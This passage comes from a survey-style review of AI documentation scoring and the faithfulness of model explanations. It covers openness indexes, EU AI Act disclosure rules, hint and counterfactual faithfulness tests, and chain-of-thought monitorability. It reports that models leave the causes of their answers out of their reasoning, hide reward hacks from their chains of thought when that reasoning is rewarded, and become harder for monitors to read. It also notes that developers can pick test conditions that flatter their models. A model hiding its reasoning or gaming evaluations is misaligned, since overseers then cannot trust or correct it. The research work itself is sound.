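They also used two earlier studies in which over 190 people took a quiz after reading explanations, and found that higher scores went with better quiz results. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people are bound to do better on a quiz if they can look up the answers. In the loan study, some participants saw only the basic explanation, which didn't contain the answers to five of the seven questions, while others could also open material drawn from 58 web pages, which did.

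Despite its name, the metric measures completeness, not explainability. Sovrano and Vitali say that it doesn't check truth and recommend using it alongside measures that do. A system card with confident but false answers to every question would get an excellent score.

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) compared DoXpert, a later tool built on the same idea, with three legal experts. They turned the EU AI Act's documentation requirements into a list of questions. DoXpert finds the paragraphs that best answer each question and scores them, using ChatGPT only to paraphrase. The tool and the experts assessed the same documentation for two programs, one for credit assessment and one for estimating medical expenses.

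DoXpert's scores had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the experts' judgments. ChatGPT on its own, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did poorly, especially on long documents. Those models are several generations old, so newer ones may well do better. But the test covered only two documents about small prediction programs, so it can't establish how accurately an AI agent scores a 200-page system card. To establish that, Mamirov and colleagues would need a similar test in which people label a sample of the same subsections.

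### Fourteen kinds of openness

Reviewers score openness mostly by checking whether a component exists and whether its licence lets people use it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) divided openness into 14 dimensions and surveyed more than 45 AI systems whose makers called them open. Many were "open weight" at best. Calling a model open while withholding most of it is known as open-washing.

Their 14 dimensions became the criteria of the European Open Source AI Index, which is also based at Radboud. Each criterion gets a grade of open, partial or closed, and the group's original table counted these as 1, 0.5 and 0. The criteria fall into three groups:

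- **Availability:** data and weights, for the base model and again for the end-user model, and training code.
- **Documentation:** code documentation, hardware, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, model card, and datasheet (a structured description of a dataset).
- **Access:** a packaged release, an API, and licences.

The base model is what pre-training produces, and the end-user model is the version people talk to. The index grades them separately because developers often publish the fine-tuning data but not the much larger pre-training data.

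Six of the index's 14 criteria concern documentation, so its scores don't measure openness alone. A peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the base model's weights, which favours universities over companies.

*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide to the index, distinguishes four things a developer can disclose about its data: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. Any one of them satisfies the index, so a model with "open" data may come with only a list of sources. Someone who wants to retrain the model needs the dataset or at least the filtering method. Blankvoort also warns that openly licensed datasets can contain copyrighted material, so a dataset's licence doesn't settle who owns its contents.

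In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index covered about 120 model families. The list seems to run from most to least open. YuLan (from a Chinese university), Apertus (from Switzerland), BLOOMZ and OLMo are at the top, and all of them come from universities, non-profits or public projects. Grok 2 is second from last.

IBM's Granite ranks only a little above the bottom third of the list, although IBM has by far the highest score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The two reviews cover different versions of Granite, but the results probably differ mainly because IBM describes a great deal that it doesn't release.

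The index's maintainers care most about data. They criticised Mistral for releasing the weights of Mistral Large 3 without its data soon after the company signed a letter supporting open data, and argued that such releases draw attention away from more open projects like Apertus. Their criticism concerns what Europe's AI industry needs, and a small company that only wants to run a good model on its own computers may be happy with the weights.

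### The Model Openness Framework

The Model Openness Framework, from the Linux Foundation's Generative AI Commons project, assigns models to classes instead of giving them a total score. It has three classes, and a model's class depends on which of 17 components its developer has released (Le Hors, 2026, *MOT*). Each class includes everything required by the one before it.

| Class | Required components | What people can do with the model |
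|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use it, change it and build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Class III plus training, inference and evaluation code, and evaluation data | Study the training process and check test results |
| I, Open Science Model | Class II plus research paper, training datasets, data-processing code and intermediate weights | Audit the whole process and build a similar model |

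The framework uses "completeness" for the range of components released, and "openness" only for their licences. A component counts as open if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because their licences prohibit certain uses.

Anyone can grade a model with the Model Openness Tool, a free online form. According to LF AI's *Model Openness Tool* page, the form first checks for a licence on the component itself, then for one covering all components of that type, then for one covering the whole release. A component covered by none of these counts as closed. The form also accepts some substitutions. For example, test results can be part of the model card, and a separate data card is unnecessary if the model card describes the data.

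### One model under both systems

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a good test case because it is a widely known open-weight model from a company that keeps its other leading models private.

The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry lists some evidence for seven of the 14 criteria: both kinds of weights, hardware, a preprint, a model card, an API and licences. It lists nothing for either kind of data, for training code, code documentation, a datasheet or a package, and notes that there is no peer-reviewed paper. The licence criterion can be only partly met because the Apache licence covers only the weights, so gpt-oss would get at most 6.5 out of 14 under the original scoring. It is about halfway down the index's list, far above Mistral Large 3.

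gpt-oss probably doesn't qualify for any class under the Model Openness Framework. The weights pass easily. OpenAI's model card describes the architecture and gives test results, and a detailed report can replace a paper. But the data card requires OpenAI to describe the training data, at least in the model card, and the European index found no such description worth recording. The documents also need their own open licence. A lenient grader might accept a few general remarks about the data and treat the Apache licence as covering the whole release, which would put gpt-oss in Class III. It can't qualify for Class II without the training code.

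The two systems start from the same facts, but their results look very different because the European index gives partial credit for every component, while under the framework a model that lacks any required component doesn't qualify for the class. The index is better for comparing models that are all somewhat closed, and the framework is better for finding out whether a particular use is possible.

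A third system, the Artificial Analysis index, gives the most credit to proprietary models. Open weights earn 3 points, but a closed model still earns 2 if people can reach it through an unrestricted API. The total is out of 18, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index, OLMo had the highest score, 89, or 16 points. gpt-oss disclosed little besides its weights. The systems agree fairly well about the most open models and about gpt-oss's main weakness, and differ mostly in how much credit they give to models in between.

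### What EU law requires

Mamirov and colleagues took their topics partly from the EU AI Act's Annex IV and call the resulting scores "compliance". This is misleading because Annex IV is about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of large language models have separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which divide documentation into a private part and a public one.

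The private part is for regulators, who can ask to see it, and for companies that build products on the model. The Model Documentation Form, from a voluntary EU code of practice, is a template for this part. It covers the model's architecture and size, its licences and intended uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing and energy it took. The form shows who should receive each item. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of this information, but they don't have to.

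Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the private part, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption gives companies a legal reason to call a model open, which is one reason Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wanted a practical way to check such claims.

The public part is a summary of the training data, which open-source developers must publish too. The European Commission's template has three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the rough amount of each type of data. The second describes the sources, including large public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and AI-generated data. Large companies have to name the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content scraped, but they don't have to list individual works. The third section explains how the developer respected copyright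 holders' requests to opt out and removed illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

A published summary may still omit information the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. In its *Ministral 3 3B* evaluation, the lab gave Mistral's summary for that small model 57.93% for transparency and 58.93% for usefulness, a C on both. The summary mostly followed the template's structure but gave less detail than required, with no list of scraped domains and no full list of the large public datasets. It was also largely identical to the summaries for the other Ministral 3 models. The grades are the lab's own assessment, not a legal ruling, and one company's summary is weak evidence about compliance in general.

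Mistral's disclosures suggest that the law can get information that a voluntary index can't. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 index, gave the company no point for disclosing how it acquired its data and quoted its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral did publish some information about the training data for Ministral 3, but not the list of domains, which a newspaper or blogger would need to find out whether Mistral had scraped their site.

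## Faithfulness, and standardised queries that test it

A reader who can't find a fact in a developer's documents could try asking the model. Researchers use some standardised queries to ask a model for facts about itself, such as who made it or what its training data contained. They use others to ask why it gave an answer, and then test whether the stated reason is faithful.

### Asking a model about itself

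The maker's name is about the easiest such fact to check, and many models get it wrong. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 language models questions such as "Who are you?", and seven (25.93%) misstated their identity. They also list earlier incidents, such as Google's Gemini-Pro identifying itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin and GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3.

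*Just Ask* (2026) found almost the same rate in newer models. Of 41 models, 11 (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming different companies in reply to different prompts. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts, so its error rates don't show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. The wrong answers again mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

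A model has no record of its own development. It produces a likely continuation of the question, and ChatGPT appears in web text far more often than a small company's model does. Li and colleagues blame developers who don't fine-tune their models to give the right name. *Just Ask* suggests that the fine-tuning data may also contribute to the problem, because so much of it comes from the famous labs.

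A model that names the wrong developer can appear to be a copy of another model. When Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, users suspected it was a rebranded ChatGPT, while iFlytek blamed training data that many companies share. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of models that misidentified themselves with those of other models, found them clearly different, and concluded that the models were hallucinating. The comparison is good evidence against direct copying, but it can't rule out that a developer trained its model on ChatGPT's output.

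A correct name is not much better as evidence, because the model is probably repeating what its developer taught it or wrote in the system prompt. Answers about training data are even harder to check. Unless the developer has published a list of sources, which a reader could consult instead, nobody outside can tell a correct answer from an invented one. At least one of the confused models in *Just Ask* came from AllenAI, which makes the fully open OLMo models. Readers can look up the training data for OLMo models, whatever a model says about its maker.

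### Adding a hint

A model's explanations are hard to check because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, researchers have no true explanations to compare them with. Researchers can instead change the prompt, observe the effect on the answer, and check whether the explanation reflects the change.

The most common version uses a hint:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the answer.
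2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those explanations acknowledge the hint.

The score is the number of acknowledgements divided by the number of switches. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 questions, 200 answers switch to the hinted option, and 60 of those 200 explanations mention the hint. The rate is 60/200, or 30%. The other 800 questions don't count, because on those there is no sign that the hint changed anything. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

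$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200}}$$

or about 24% to 36%.

Some of the 200 answers would have switched anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries. Those explanations had no influence to report, so counting them makes the model look less faithful than it is. A simple correction estimates their number from the answers that moved to an option nobody hinted at. If *s* answers switched to the hinted option, *o* moved to some other option, *m* explanations mention the hint and each question has *k* options, the corrected rate is

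$$\frac{m}{s - \dfrac{o}{k-2}}$$

With four options, the 50 answers that moved elsewhere were chance moves to the two other options, an average of 25 each. About 25 of the 200 switches were therefore probably chance too, so the corrected rate is 60/175, or 34%.

This assumes that answers that change by chance spread evenly over the options, and that none of the responses with such changes mention the hint. Neither assumption is quite true; for example, models choose some wrong options more often than others. A more direct check is to ask the question twice without a hint and count how often the answer changes to the option the hint would point to. To reduce the effect of noise, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filtering method to make tests of this kind less sensitive to questions where chance dominates.

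### What hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. In others, a supposed expert suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for the answers and did not mention the bias.

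Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness a little at first, then stopped improving it. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2% of its chains mentioned them.

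Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models from nine families, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

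How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They least often acknowledged consistency hints, which press a model to agree with an earlier answer (35.5%), and sycophancy hints, which tell it what the user thinks (53.9%). The tenant who mentioned her own opinion about withholding rent had, in effect, given the model a sycophancy hint. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in grading code. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, found an even larger difference on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

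Results also depend on whether a researcher checks the chain of thought or the final answer. In Young's study, a keyword search found that about 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most things. Either way, people who see only the answer learn much less about what influenced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists products, including OpenAI's, that show a summary of the reasoning rather than the original.

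### Changing a concept in the question

Hints are added artificially, but real questions also contain many details that might bias a model. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

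Matton and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions of the question that each change or remove only one concept. The tested model answers every version 50 times. The method then assigns each concept two numbers.

The first is its causal effect, which is how far the model's answers move when the concept changes:

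$$CE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(P(\text{answer}\mid x_i)\;\|\;P(\text{answer}\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original question, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> are the changed versions, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 if the two sets are identical.

The other number is the explanation-implied effect, the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across a question's concepts. It is near 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter, near 0 if the two numbers are unrelated, and negative if the explanations more often mention the concepts that matter less.

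The team tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily change with more questions.

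The individual cases are more informative than the averages. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements, the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help.

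So the mention of wealth helped cause the refusal, probably because OpenAI had trained the model to be careful about social groups. That caution is reasonable, but the explanation omitted it and attributed the refusal to the ambiguity of the question. The omission was worse in GPT-3.5, which became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when the men's wealth was swapped. Its explanations didn't mention wealth as a reason. Across the whole set, this kind of hidden bias was more common in GPT-3.5, even though it had the best score.

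In a medical case about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment (0.32), but the model never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who checked only the evidence cited in the explanations would have missed the factor that most affected the choice.

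The score is less reliable when no concept in a question has much effect on the model's answer. On the bake-sale question, Claude kept answering "undetermined" whatever the researchers changed, and all three concepts had an effect of 0.03. Its score of 0.45 therefore depends on tiny differences, and the interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00. The method also relies on GPT-4o to write the altered questions and judge the explanations. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o generally did this well but made some errors, and they say the method can fail when two concepts are correlated.

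### Shortening or corrupting the chain of thought

Hint and concept tests change the question, but in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning instead. If a model would have given the same answer without half its chain of thought, that half can't have produced the answer.

They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They then tried four changes:

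- **Truncation:** cut the chain after each sentence in turn and ask for an answer straight away.
- **Added mistakes:** insert an error into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
- **Filler:** replace the whole chain with dots, to see whether extra computing time alone improves accuracy.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the chain, to see whether the original wording carried a hidden code.

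In one example, the model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. It was clearly using its written reasoning, because when the researchers changed the 24% in that reasoning to 20%, it continued from the error and got 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

To score the first two tests, a researcher plots how often the answer matches the original against how much of the chain the model kept, and measures the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean it depended more on the reasoning.

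| Question set | Truncation score | Mistakes score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
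| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. Filler text did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the chain barely reduced it. These results are evidence against hidden computation and against codes hidden in the wording, at least in a model from 2023.

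On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often produce the answer without first writing out its reasoning.

A low score doesn't prove that a chain is false, though. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. It might settle on the answer "copper spoon" and then write that metals conduct heat, which may well be why that answer was likely in the first place. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful. A high score doesn't prove that a chain is faithful, either. The tenant's chatbot might depend on every sentence it wrote about landlords' duties, but her opinion might have determined which sentences it wrote.

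### Does leaving out the cause make an explanation unfaithful?

People who cite hint tests usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The hint caused the answer.
2. The explanation doesn't mention the hint.
3. A faithful explanation mentions what caused the answer.
4. Therefore the explanation is unfaithful.

The first premise is true on average once a researcher has corrected for chance, but it is uncertain for any single answer. In the worked example, about 25 of the 200 switches were probably chance, and the data don't show which ones. A hint test can therefore give a rate for a model but can't establish whether one explanation is faithful. Repeating each question 50 times, as Matton and colleagues did, comes closer to doing so, but the uncertainty can still be large. GPT-4o's score on the bake-sale question was −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

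The second premise depends heavily on which judge reads the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young gave the same 10,276 cases to three automated judges. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of them. The same search followed by a panel of language models found them in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which applied a stricter standard by requiring the hint to be "load-bearing" in the reasoning, found them in 69.7%.

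That is a gap of almost 13 percentage points with no change in the explanations. For Qwen3.5-27B, the gap between the panel and Claude was 30.6 points. On sycophancy hints, agreement between judges was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The statistical interval in the worked example is only 6 points either way, so the choice of judge can easily matter more than the number of questions.

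The judges disagree partly because "mention" is vague. A chain of thought might include the user's preference for C, work through the problem and settle on C without indicating whether the preference affected the answer. A phrase search would count this as a mention, but a stricter judge might not. The top rate in *Lie to Me*, 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, comes from the strict judge, while the panel gave the same model 97.6%. Comparing either number with the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1 is risky because they used a different judge.

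The third premise is the most doubtful. No explanation lists every cause. For example, a doctor who explains a diagnosis doesn't mention the colleague who suggested the right blood test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes chains that failed a hint test and replaces each with three dots. A chain scores 1 if the answer then changes and 0 if it stays the same. A chain that scores 1 affected the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

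This is a fair objection to calling such a chain mere decoration. But the hint may have shaped the chain, which then shaped the answer, and someone reading the chain still wouldn't learn about the hint. The two tests measure different things, so the same chain can fail one and pass the other.

A more useful version of the third premise is that a faithful explanation includes any cause whose omission would mislead the reader. In the nurse example, GPT-3.5 praised the younger candidate's problem-solving when that candidate was the woman, and the older candidate's experience when the older one was. Because the stated reasons changed to suit whichever candidate was female, they can't fully explain the model's choices, and they would clearly mislead an employer into concluding that gender played no part. Omitting the hint is much less serious for a chemistry question where the stated steps are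 sound and would have led to the same answer without it, but most hint tests score the two cases alike.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness or self-consistency?

A deeper objection is that these tests compare a model's answers with its other answers and with its explanations, but don't examine its internal workings. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests therefore measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another.

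Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, propose self-consistency checks as a measure of faithfulness because a model's true reasons are inaccessible and many models are available only through an API. For example, if a model's explanation is that a review would be positive without a certain sentence, a researcher can delete the sentence and ask the model again whether the review is positive. They found that the results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task, and concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general.

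How much the objection matters depends on the kind of claim in the explanation. "The candidate's gender played no part" is a claim about how the answer depends on the question. Changing the gender tests it directly, and can show that it is false without anyone looking inside the model. The objection does hold for a claim about the steps between the question and the answer, such as "I first worked out the dosage and then ruled out option B", because two models could go through different steps and still behave identically in every test described so far. Lanham and colleagues list as a key limitation of their work that they had no separate way to know the model's real reasoning.

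The tests are therefore better at detecting false explanations than at confirming true ones. If the researcher has accounted for random variation and errors by the judge, a failure shows at least that the model's behaviour contradicts something it said. But a model can pass even if it reached its answer in a way its explanation doesn't describe.

### Scores that depend on the test

If the tests all measured one underlying property, they would rank models and tasks in roughly the same order. Lanham and colleagues' truncation and mistakes tests rank the eight question sets in the same order, except that MMLU and HellaSwag change places, but these tests are two versions of one idea. Parcalabescu and Frank compared a wider range of faithfulness measures on the same data and got divergent results.

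The prompt also affects faithfulness. When Matton and colleagues prompted models to avoid stereotypes, the explanations didn't become more faithful, and in some cases they became less so. A developer could choose a combination of test conditions that favours its model without breaking any rule, for instance by using hints about harmful behaviour, searching the chain of thought rather than the answer, and having a lenient judge count the mentions. A single faithfulness percentage means little unless the report also gives the hint, the question set, the text examined and the judge.

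### Chain-of-thought monitorability

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. This requires only enough information for a monitor, usually another language model, to detect the problem, not a complete account of what caused an answer. Monitorability is the degree to which someone can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main test suite. Some of its tests are hint tests with a different scoring rule, in which a monitor reads the chain of thought without the final answer and predicts whether the hint influenced the model. Other tests check whether the chain of thought reveals the steps needed to solve a task, such as which theorems the model applied, or a property of the result, such as a false claim to have finished.

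The suite's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases. Guan and colleagues found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought tended to be easier to monitor.

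The trend since then has been downwards. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, Wang, Low and colleagues looked for causes. As proxies for monitorability, they studied how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can alter its chain of thought on request, which is called controllability. A model that is good at either could more easily hide its reasoning from a monitor.

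Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lowering it is a large part of the purpose of pre-training. Some changes of architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. The team concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Lanham and colleagues had seen an early form of this in 2023, when their larger model relied less on its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

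Wang, Low and colleagues call both stand-ins imperfect, and controllability is particularly open to doubt. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitoring test used. The link between controllability and training is also unsettled. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability was low and fell with more post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the November finding unless the type of training matters.

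More direct evidence, however, supports the November paper. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's system card for its proprietary model Astra, which reports that Astra scored lower than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make leading models monitorable and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

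Training can also directly make a model's reasoning less faithful. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which the training process could see and reward the chain of thought. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task) out of its reasoning at the start of the run, and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. Google didn't release the model, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that rewarding the reasoning made the model mention fewer of its hacks.

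*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models specifically to be easier to monitor, which worked in several settings and also improved faithfulness. It treats missing information as the most serious failure, ahead of reasoning that people can't follow and monitors that misread clear text, because no monitor can recover what the chain of thought leaves out. It is still unknown how well the improvement survives further training or a model that adapts to evade the monitor.

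## Whether explanations help people predict and judge a model

People often read an explanation because they expect to use the model again. A doctor who reads a chatbot's explanation of why it rated one patient at low risk of heart disease wants to know how it will rate the next patient. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets her predict that rating. This differs from its plausibility, which is how convincing she finds it, because a convincing explanation can lead her to the wrong prediction.

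In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Most readers would find that reasonable and expect the same choice if the men and women changed places. When the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve into the men. The principle can't explain both choices, and the pedestrians' gender apparently mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

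### Predicting answers with and without the explanation

The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer and explanation.
2. Choose new questions that resemble the original, which researchers call counterfactuals.
3. Show readers the original question and answer, and ask them to predict the model's answers to the new questions.
4. Have readers make the same predictions with the explanation in view.
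5. Put the new questions to the model and count the correct predictions.

A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The readers can be people or language models. The score is the gain in accuracy, and Mayne and colleagues also divide it by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

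In an invented example, readers predict a model's answers to 200 new questions and get 140 right (70%). With the explanations, they correct 20 of their mistakes but change 8 correct predictions to wrong ones, for a total of 152 right (76%). They gain 6 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 6/30, or 20%.

The gain also needs a margin of error. If the same readers predict both times, the 95% interval is about 1 to 11 points. With two separate groups, it is about −3 to 15 points, so the researcher can't rule out that the explanations had no effect. The drawback of using the same people is that they remember their first guess, whereas an AI reader can start afresh each time.

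### The control condition and the new questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to run this kind of test on explanations in ordinary prose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions, and annotators judged what each explanation implied about the model's answers to related questions. In one case, GPT-4 said a BLT would be hard to get in Casablanca because it contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The annotators expected the model to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly would not be hard to find.

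The annotators' predictions were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4. These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions, and a reader who assumes that the model is usually correct can do much better by answering the questions herself. The explanations might have added anywhere from nothing to about 30 points.

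The test could at least detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

The choice of new questions matters as much as the control. If the questions nearly repeat the original, readers can succeed by repeating the original answer, so the explanation adds little. If they are too different, readers need information the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from the 2023 work in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up question compares a pea with a dollar bill. A reader who understands the model's reasoning perfectly will still fail if she doesn't know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

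Mayne and colleagues avoided both extremes by taking real records from seven datasets, including ones on heart patients, bank customers and employees who might quit. Each new case differed from the original record in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This method keeps the cases realistic, but it suits structured records better than open conversation.

### Results with AI readers

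Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Five models, at least three of them also among the 18, predicted the tested models' behaviour. Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. The normalised gain was largest on diabetes cases (42.8% on average) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

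Some explanations misled readers: in about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models, and 15% for the smallest, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. No explanation could fix part of the remaining error, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. Readers given the explanations reached 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

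The form of an explanation can greatly affect how much it helps predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three small open-weight models would answer 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages. Before each prediction, GPT-5-mini saw the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

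| Explanation of the original answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
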